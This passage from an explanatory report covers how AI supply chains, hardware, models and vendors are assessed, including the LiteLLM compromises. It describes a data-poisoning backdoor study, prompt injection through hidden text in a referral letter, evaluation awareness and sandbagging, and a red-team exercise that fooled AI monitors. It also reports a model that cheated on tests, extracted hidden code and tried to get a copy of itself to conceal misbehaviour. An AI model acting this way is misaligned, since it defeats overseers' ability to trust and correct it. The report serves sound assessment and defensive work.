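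A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail, so its report isn't a certificate. According to Kondziela and colleagues, the maker decides whether to publish the report, so a buyer who finds none can't tell whether the device was never reviewed or the maker disliked the result. The maker can also withhold a serious finding while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. Reviews have no standard duration, because the maker and the reviewer negotiate how much work to do.

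The firmware hash in the report addresses part of the problem LiteLLM's users had when the package they downloaded didn't match the public source code. A data centre can hash the firmware on its own servers and check that the two hashes match. But the reviewer reads source code, while the server runs a compiled version. Unless the reviewer compiles the code and gets the same hash, the server may be running a different program from the one reviewed. Each new release also needs a follow-up review, although the reviewer can concentrate on the changes.

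### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Common Criteria is an older international scheme that certifies products from smart cards to operating systems. The maker writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and the operating conditions it needs. The maker often has to follow a standard template for that kind of product. A laboratory then checks the claims, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency oversees, is the authority in the United States and also approves the laboratories. More than 30 countries recognize each other's certificates, though mostly for the less demanding evaluations.

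The certificate covers one version of the product, set up as the security target describes. If the security target includes the assumption that only trusted staff can touch the server, the laboratory doesn't have to try physical attacks. Some countries grade evaluations from 1 to 7, but the grade measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how hard the product is to break. A simple evaluation may take about six months, and a demanding one can take well over a year.

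FIPS 140-3 is an American government standard with a much narrower scope. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the scheme with Canada's cyber security agency. Independent companies do the testing, and NIST requires each laboratory to be accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which NIST also runs.

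The maker hires a laboratory and hands over the module and its documents. The laboratory tests it against a fixed list of requirements and sends its report to NIST, where it waits in a public queue. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the government's review starts once the laboratory has paid a fee and staff are available. Reviewers may send questions back to the laboratory or the maker. If everything is in order, NIST publishes a certificate.

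Most of the time needed for validation is spent waiting. Lawlor (2025) estimates two to four months for testing and about a year for the whole process at Level 1, the least demanding of four levels. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives 18 to 30 months and a cost that can easily exceed $200,000, but it covers dedicated key-protection devices, for which vendors usually seek a higher level. The queue may also have shortened since then. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that NIST had been reducing its backlog over the previous year, although Archer's company sells these modules and has an interest in being optimistic.

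Certificates generally last five years, but some products' firmware changes every few months, so the scheme has procedures for approving updates. A buyer also needs to check what the certified module covers. An AI server can contain a certified encryption module and still let one customer read another's memory, because the laboratory never examined that part of the machine. The *SL5 Standard* makes suitable use of FIPS certificates by requiring Level 3 modules in the devices that encrypt traffic between data centres. It also calls for two of these devices, from different makers, in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

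### What a chip can say about itself

Remote attestation is meant to show a customer what a machine is running now, whereas a certificate describes a product as it left the laboratory. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip during manufacture. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of firmware before running it. To check the machine, a customer sends it a random number, and the chip returns that number and the hashes with a signature that only its secret key can produce. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The customer checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware, perhaps from S.A.F.E. reports.

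A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded the expected firmware. The firmware may still have flaws, and a chip with a Trojan in its circuits could also produce a valid attestation.

The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, published in 2025, exposed another limit. Academic teams placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypted data in memory, but the same data in the same place always produced the same encrypted text, so an observer could recognize repeats. Some of the teams used this to recover the processors' attestation keys, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The equipment cost about $1,000 or less.

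The results matter for AI chips even though the researchers took the keys from ordinary processors. The *SL5 Standard* notes that some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell depend on the processor beside it, and that commercial makers don't promise to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable if the main worry is a remote hacker. It's less reassuring for a hospital that wants protection from a dishonest employee of its cloud provider, who can walk up to the server. An assessor who relies on attestation therefore still has to inspect the data centre.

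### Data centres and RAND's five levels

Many of the tests in a data centre are simple. An assessor can try to follow an employee through a door, or set off an alarm and time the guards. The government rules that the *SL5 Standard* borrows give guards five minutes to respond to an alarm in a room where sensitive material lies in the open. The assessor can also hire people to attack the network. If they get in, they have found a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that these people couldn't get in during the time they had.

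How skilled the attackers should be depends on whom the data centre has to keep out. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organization RAND. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The report lists 38 ways to steal them and sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

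| Level | Should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
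| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels give assessors something definite to test against, and others have built on them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo called for a national effort to reach the top level. A task force with members from AI companies, government and data centres published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard* in March 2026, aiming to make the top level possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research know-how, which is harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. It lists 44 ways to steal this know-how and defines five levels of its own.

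The draft standard limits how fast data can physically leave the part of the data centre that holds the model's weights. This is one of its best ideas, and an outsider can easily check it. If a model takes up two terabytes and the line carries 10 kilobytes a second, copying the model out would take more than six years. The limit works even if nobody notices the thief, and it would also slow an AI system that tried to copy itself out. But it works only when the data that has to leave is much smaller than the model, and the draft allows no connection to outside networks. A company could do its most sensitive research under these rules but couldn't run an assistant for a hospital to use.

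The draft is also weak on independence. Under the government rules it adapts, an outside official accredits a secure facility. The draft gives that job to the chief security officer or site security manager of the organization that wants to use the facility.

### Chips that report where they are

Custody records usually end when the buyer takes delivery. American lawmakers want to track AI chips after that, mainly because smugglers have been sending them to China in breach of export controls. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December 2026 the last senator whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The Korea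 Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not yet endorsed the measure in November.

It isn't clear how much tracking the law would require. A House committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 0 in March. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from supporters in Congress, says that version made location checks mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says it required neither location tracking nor a way to switch chips off remotely. The wording Eastland describes would let the Commerce Department accept inventory monitoring instead.

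Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check a chip's location. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip declared to be in Kuala Lumpur is actually in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur will take at least about 25 milliseconds to arrive. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but manipulating the network can't make it look closer.

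A smuggler's best option is to steal the chip's secret key and use it to answer location checks from a computer in Kuala Lumpur. Because smugglers have unlimited physical access to the chip, its maker would have to protect the key against the kinds of physical attack that commercial products usually aren't designed to resist.

Two developments seem to weaken the objection by Nvidia and other companies that tracking chips is untested and may not be feasible. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia also announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland writes can track where processors are for American government audits.

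Nvidia's other objection, made in August 2025, is that backdoors and remote "kill switches" in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. This argument is strong for kill switches, because anyone who stole the means to send the command could shut down many data centres at once, including those that hospitals depend on. A chip that only answers a timed message adds much less risk, because it already has the key and the signing function. Tracking software falls in between. It runs on many machines and reports to a central service, so an attacker who compromised its updates could reach all of them, as happened on a smaller scale with LiteLLM. If the Commerce Department accepts such software under the new law, the software's source code and updates will need the same kind of outside review as the firmware.

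## Assessing models and how they were trained

An expert can read firmware's source code, but a model has no equivalent because nobody writes the rules it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. An assessor therefore has to study what went into the model, how it behaves in tests and how its developer runs the business around it. Most of this depends on what the developer lets the assessor see.

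Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the assessor send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer does.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its chain of thought, the working that many models write out first.
- White-box access covers the weights and the intermediate numbers the model computes from each question.
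- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions without safeguards.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Developers have some good reasons to limit access, including the risk that someone steals the weights. One possible compromise is to run the assessor's tests alongside the weights inside protected hardware, so that the assessor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the tests. OpenMined has tried this with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

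### Training data

To check training data, an assessor needs the dataset itself and records of where each part came from. Black-box tests give only hints about what the model was trained on. They are especially poor at finding backdoors, which are behaviours instilled by poisoned data that appear only in response to a particular trigger. As with a dormant hardware Trojan, there are too many possible triggers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible three-word triggers.

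Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

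The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

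Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and more harmful backdoors might need more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training commercial models normally get. Their results show how little text it takes to plant a backdoor, but not how often one would still work in a model a hospital could buy.

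The experiment shows that a percentage is a poor standard for clean data. Suppose the largest model's training text consisted of 260 million documents. If an assessor found the dataset 99.99% clean, it could still contain 26,000 bad documents, about 100 times as many as the attacker needed.

Random sampling doesn't help much either. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, a sample would have to cover about 1.2% of the dataset, or 3.1 million documents. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about five working years, and might still not recognize the poisoned one. A larger dataset would require a larger sample but no more work from the attacker.

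Automatic filters can check every document and would easily find gibberish, but a careful attacker would write something more plausible. The assessor should therefore also ask who could have put text into the dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. An assessor can check whether the developer keeps dated copies of such sources and compares them before training. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, so the assessor needs to know who they are and who reviews their work.

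### Weights and model signing

With white-box access, an assessor can retrain a copy of the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or look for unusual internal activity that might indicate a backdoor. Looking for such activity is better than guessing triggers, but no known method finds every backdoor.

Model signing solves the simpler problem of detecting changes to a model after its developer has signed it. The developer hashes each file that makes up the model, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone who receives the files can hash them again and check the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has changed even a single weight on a download site, the hashes won't match.

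A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone signed them with the developer's key. It doesn't prove that the model is safe or that the developer trained it on clean data. A developer who had unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the poisoned model in good faith. A signature also gives no protection against an attacker who has stolen the key or can slip a changed file into the release process before the developer signs it.

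Most customers can't check the signature because they use the model over the internet and never receive its files. A cloud provider could include the hash of the weights in the machine's attestation, which would tie the signed files to the running model. Otherwise, an assessor can send the same questions to the tested model and the public service and check whether the answers follow the same statistical pattern. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do this at their second level of assurance. A difference could come from an attack, but providers also sometimes switch to a compressed or weaker version without telling evaluators when their machines are overloaded.

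### The training process

An assessor who wants to know how a developer trained its models needs training logs, copies of the models saved at different stages of training, and records of how the developer used its chips. Without these, the assessor can't tell whether the developer has disclosed every model it trained. A hidden model might have no safeguards and might be easier to steal than the public one.

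Compute accounting means comparing the work a developer reports with the computing power it has. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which can provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the training and serving customers it declares account for 70 million, the assessor has to find out what happened to the other 17.6 million. Broken machines and idle time may explain the gap, but so might an undisclosed training run. The check works only if the assessor knows how many chips the developer has, including any it rents.

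### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A model that can find and exploit software flaws could do more damage if an attacker took control of it, or if it went beyond its authorization. To measure this ability, an assessor needs a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can look like a lack of skill. The assessor also needs enough time and computing power to get the model's best performance. Even then, the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the assessor finds.

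Assessors need to test safeguards on the version that customers use, with every filter switched on. If none of 300 random attempts to get past the safeguards succeeds, the assessor can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind work less than 1% of the time. But a criminal can make 10,000 attempts and will probably try other methods.

Developers also watch for abuse across accounts, since an attacker can break a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and send each from a different account. Assessors need special access to test the filters, such as permission to send far more questions than a customer could. To test the monitoring, they need ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know are theirs, because testing from a known assessor's account reveals little about how the company treats strangers. Assessors who open such accounts may be breaking the company's terms of use, so they need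 legal protection.

### The developer's internal controls

Much of the risk to customers depends on people and procedures inside the company. For example, a policy may require the security team to approve every release, but a model might be released on Tuesday and approved on Thursday. Black-box tests can't reveal this. An assessor needs decision records to notice it and staff interviews to find out whether it was unusual.

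The assessor also has to look beyond the company's best-known product. Developers keep many versions of their models, including internal tools with broader permissions and copies adapted for particular customers. A company can protect its public service well but leave the stored weights or research records exposed. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

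### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels apply to the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is terrible.

| Level | Duration | Main access | A claim it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents | A three-week test found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Skills that are hard to draw out, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
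| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, all training data, continuous monitoring | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion |
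| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown ways of evading the checks, unknown flaws in cryptography |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best that current practice could offer. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but marked both dates as uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

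Their cost estimates are also rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Firms that rely on the same model could share the cost. If 1,000 application firms split a $1 million audit, each would pay $1,000.

For supply-chain risk, AAL-2 is the first level likely to be much use. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of what the auditor can't see, including how the company guards its weights and data. An AAL-2 auditor can discover basic security failures and careless practices, which are probably more common than elaborate fraud. Even AAL-4 has a weakness, because one of its methods, destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering, is an unreliable way to find a few altered machines among thousands.

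The levels apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models and keep the weights private. They don't cover the firm that builds the hospital's assistant, although Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Their paper leaves accreditation of the auditors to a separate proposal.

### What the industry means by a third-party assessment

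The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a narrower job for assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper lists three possible roles for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, examining its safety claims with different methods, or supplying expertise and extra staff that the developer lacks. It leaves out wider auditing practices and checks on regulatory compliance.

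Its practical advice on confirming results is good. An assessor with limited time should repeat the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. Repeating them can reveal scoring mistakes, or show that a small change in a question's wording changes the result. The assessor should also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A model may do well in a hacking competition because it is good at puzzles, and still be poor at breaking into real systems.

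The Forum wants developers to engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This saves money and limits the number of people who see sensitive material. But a developer that chooses what to show can unintentionally direct the assessor to its best-protected model. An outsider who supplies extra staff for the developer's own testing works more like a contractor than an independent assessor. A customer who reads that a model had "third-party testing" should find out which of the three roles the third party had.

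### How capable is GPT-5.6 Sol?

Even an assessor with unusually good access can struggle to measure a model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, along with access to the raw chain of thought and answers to questions about the company's practices.

METR normally sums up a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

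Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the instructions ruled out, which METR counts as cheating. On one task, its interim submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

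| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the assessor discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule, which is the usual one, and above 16 hours under the other two.

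None of these rules for scoring cheating is right for every purpose. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's skill, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. If the attempt counts as a success, the model may get credit for programming ability it doesn't have. The cheating itself is an important result for a security assessor, because a model that extracts hidden source code during a test might also, if used in a hospital, take data it has no permission to use.

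METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, partly from long-term trends and partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own evidence.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that the review was only to check for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

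### When a model can recognize a test

According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, some models can tell whether they are in a test or in real use and can change their behaviour to suit. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". A model may recognize a test from an artificial task or an oddly tidy set of files. It might then follow rules that it would break elsewhere. It might also hide a dangerous skill by performing worse than it can, which researchers call "sandbagging".

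Passing a test can be much less informative when faulty models can recognize the test. Suppose 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, and a test catches 90% of the faulty ones and never fails a sound one. A pass then lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. But if faulty models recognize the test 80% of the time and behave perfectly when they do, the test catches only 18% of them, and a model that passes still has a more than 8% chance of being faulty. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much if models could recognize them from the same clues.

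METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment in its chain of thought. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was nevertheless reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

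That reasoning treats bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as suspicious, which makes sense only if the assessor knows how the developer trained the model. OpenAI avoids penalizing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, so training is less likely to teach the model to hide its intentions there. If a developer did penalize what the model writes there, a clean chain of thought would be weak evidence of good behaviour. An assessor who can't inspect the training process can't tell these cases apart, and METR accepts that an ordinary test before release can't settle the matter.

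A pass can also mislead when the model does not detect that it is being tested, because hospitals buy complete systems rather than the model alone. The firm that builds the hospital's assistant adds its own instructions, gives the model access to patient records and may change the filters. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much from a test about behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become more variable as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to several systems working together.

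### From testing models to examining companies

Some assessments in 2026 paid more attention to what happens inside AI developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use for their own work. The study examined the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission. An assessor would learn little about this risk from testing public products.

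The pilot covered four weeks, so it was a snapshot rather than the continuous oversight of AAL-3. But it applied the same exercise to four competing companies, which makes their practices easier to compare. METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is useful because readers can't judge what they can't see.

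NPR reported that in September, executives of six large technology companies, including those four, promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary and came without common rules for the evaluators. Some of the companies' earlier arrangements left evaluators with conflicts of interest.

Outside assessors can also test a company's defences against its own AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher took the place of a misbehaving model and tried to get past the systems that monitor it. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same, presumably because they have to write out much of their planning.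 That protection would disappear if a model could plan the attack without writing it down, or if the company didn't monitor what the model wrote.

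## Assessing software packages and deployed systems

Once the application firm has built a model into the hospital's assistant, an assessor has to examine everything the firm has put around the model. That includes the software packages, the connectors that let the assistant reach other systems, its permissions, and how the firm keeps logs, installs updates and responds to attacks.

### What to examine in a working system

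The assessor starts by finding out what is installed. The packages developers choose bring in others, so the assistant may contain hundreds that nobody at the application firm chose. The model may come from a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish one. Files in some older model formats can run code on the computer that loads them, so the firm should accept only formats that store only data. It should request a model by its hash as well as its name, because the account owner can replace the files behind a name.

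A gateway needs close attention because it holds many keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) explains how a user with few privileges could have become an administrator of the LiteLLM gateway and then run code on its server. That would have exposed the keys for every model provider the gateway used. Encrypting the stored keys gave little protection because the decryption key was on the same server. Obsidian reported the flaws in February 2026, and LiteLLM released the last of the fixes on 25 April.

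Connectors let a model read files, search databases or operate other software. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In April 2026 the security company OX Security warned that part of Anthropic's MCP software would run any command it received. According to LiteLLM (2026), which fixed the problem in its gateway, an attacker would have needed a valid key to exploit it there. An assessor should ask how many people and programs have such a key.

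The hospital's assistant writes summaries, so it needs to read the record of the patient in the room. If the application firm gives it an account that can read and change every record, an attacker who takes control of the assistant can do the same. The attacker may not need to break in, because a referral letter could contain hidden text that tells the model to copy other patients' details into its summary. This is called prompt injection. An assessor can test for it by planting such a letter in a copy of the system that contains only invented patients. The assessor can also log in with the assistant's credentials and check what the hospital's other systems allow, because limits enforced there still work when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

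The firm can use logs to reconstruct what the assistant did, but logs can also leak secrets. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that its records of one kind of safety check could include customers' keys in plain text, readable by anyone with access to the logs. An assessor can send a fake key through the system and search the logs for it.

### How a security scanner led to malware

The March attack on LiteLLM began with another company's incomplete response to an earlier intrusion. Aqua Security, which maintains the Trivy scanner, disclosed that intrusion on 1 March 2026 and replaced its passwords and keys, but it didn't cancel the old ones all at once. Aqua, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), says the attacker could have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones over the next few days.

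On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, a site where developers store and build software. A project could then get the malicious version if it requested an older one by label, but not if it requested it by hash.

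LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes each version. Dholakia and Jaff list three weaknesses that made this dangerous. LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of Trivy to use. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

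On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both sent the secrets they collected to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever any program written in Python started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Trend Micro (2026) adds that on Kubernetes, a system for managing many machines together, the malware could steal secrets from the whole group and install a backdoor on the machines themselves.

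A firm could receive the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because installing another package could automatically install LiteLLM's newest version. Firms that had pinned an earlier version, meaning that their systems would install only that version, were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's hosted service and its official container image, a ready-to-run bundle with pinned packages. LiteLLM estimates that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a window of more than five hours, may be affected.

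### How many victims?

The OECD's figure of more than 2,500 organizations probably comes from two security companies. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The article also reports CloudSEK's estimate that the attack had exposed close to 2,500 organizations.

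These numbers are close, but they don't measure quite the same thing. One company can own several internet domains, and finding a company's domain in stolen data doesn't prove that anyone used the data to break in. The OECD names no source for its other figure, 434,000 affected software pipelines, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of losses yet.

Download counts are much larger. Trend Micro reports about 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day and 95 million in a month, but these figures measure the package's popularity and include every version. At that daily rate, people and automated systems would download it about 95,000 times in 40 minutes, and an unknown share of those downloads would be older, safe versions. An insurer who mistook one day's downloads for victims would get a number more than a thousand times the number of domains Hudson Rock found.

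The October attack has a better download count. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version itself. It also cites a report that the attack hit tens of thousands of users, which may be too high because one automated system can download the same package hundreds of times.

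### Bills of materials

A firm has to know what it uses before it can tell whether it was a victim. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For ordinary software, it usually gives each package's name and version, and often its hash. A firm with a complete list can search for LiteLLM 1.82.8 in seconds instead of asking every team. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, with details such as their origin, their licences and the base model of any fine-tuned model. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for this information.

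The May 2026 attack on Mistral's package shows why it helps to know what a product contains. LiteLLM could tell its users they were unaffected because its code contacted Mistral's service directly and never installed the package.

An assessor can check the list of packages against a scan of the installed system. Datasets are much harder to check, because a model's weights don't include a list of its training data. An application firm that rents its model over the internet can only copy what the model developer tells it. A bill of materials also doesn't show whether the listed components are safe.

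Most bills of materials leave out the tools that developers used to build the product. Trivy wasn't part of the LiteLLM package, so even a perfect list of the package's contents would have omitted the scanner that attackers used to get in. An assessor therefore needs a second list of everything that runs in the release pipeline and the secrets each tool can access.

### Signed build records

A signed build record connects a finished package to its source code. The build system records which source code it used, which instructions it followed and the hash of the result, then signs the record. SLSA, a common framework, defines three levels for these records. The first requires a record to exist, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the steps that build the package, so that a malicious step can't forge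 a record. After the March attack, LiteLLM said it was adding SLSA records so that users could check where a release came from.

Such records could have exposed the March malware, which apparently never went through the normal build and so would have had no valid record. But the records protect only users whose systems refuse packages without a valid one.

In October the attackers took over the release pipeline, so their malicious version had a genuine signature. Help Net Security reported that the container image's build record listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real project is BerriAI/litellm. A system that compared the two names would have rejected the release, which would have passed a check of the signature alone. An assessor can test whether a firm's installation system checks the source by giving it a harmless package with a valid signature and the wrong source.

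### What four common credentials test

Hospitals are more likely to see a vendor's certificates than its build records. SOC 2, a common credential among American software companies, is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A licensed accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls for availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. The firm then issues an attestation, which is a signed opinion about those controls. An attestation is not strictly a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

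| Credential | What the assessor tests | Who issues the result | Product or management system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether controls are well designed on one date | A licensed accounting firm | Controls around a service |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether they also worked over a period, often three to twelve months | A licensed accounting firm | Controls around a service |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing information-security risks | A certification body | Management system |
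| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether it has a similar system for AI risks, including effects on people | A certification body | Management system |
| AIUC-1 | Whether an AI agent's safeguards exist and withstand attempts to defeat them | An auditor approved by the standard's owner | Both |

A Type II report is much more useful than a Type I, but it relies on samples. Suppose a company made 500 releases in a year and skipped the required approval for ten of them. An auditor who checked 25 releases at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

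An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits each year. The company can leave out controls it considers irrelevant if it gives reasons. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company can satisfy it and still sell an assistant that follows malicious instructions in a referral letter, because the auditor doesn't have to test the assistant by attacking it. Buyers should check that the certification body is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

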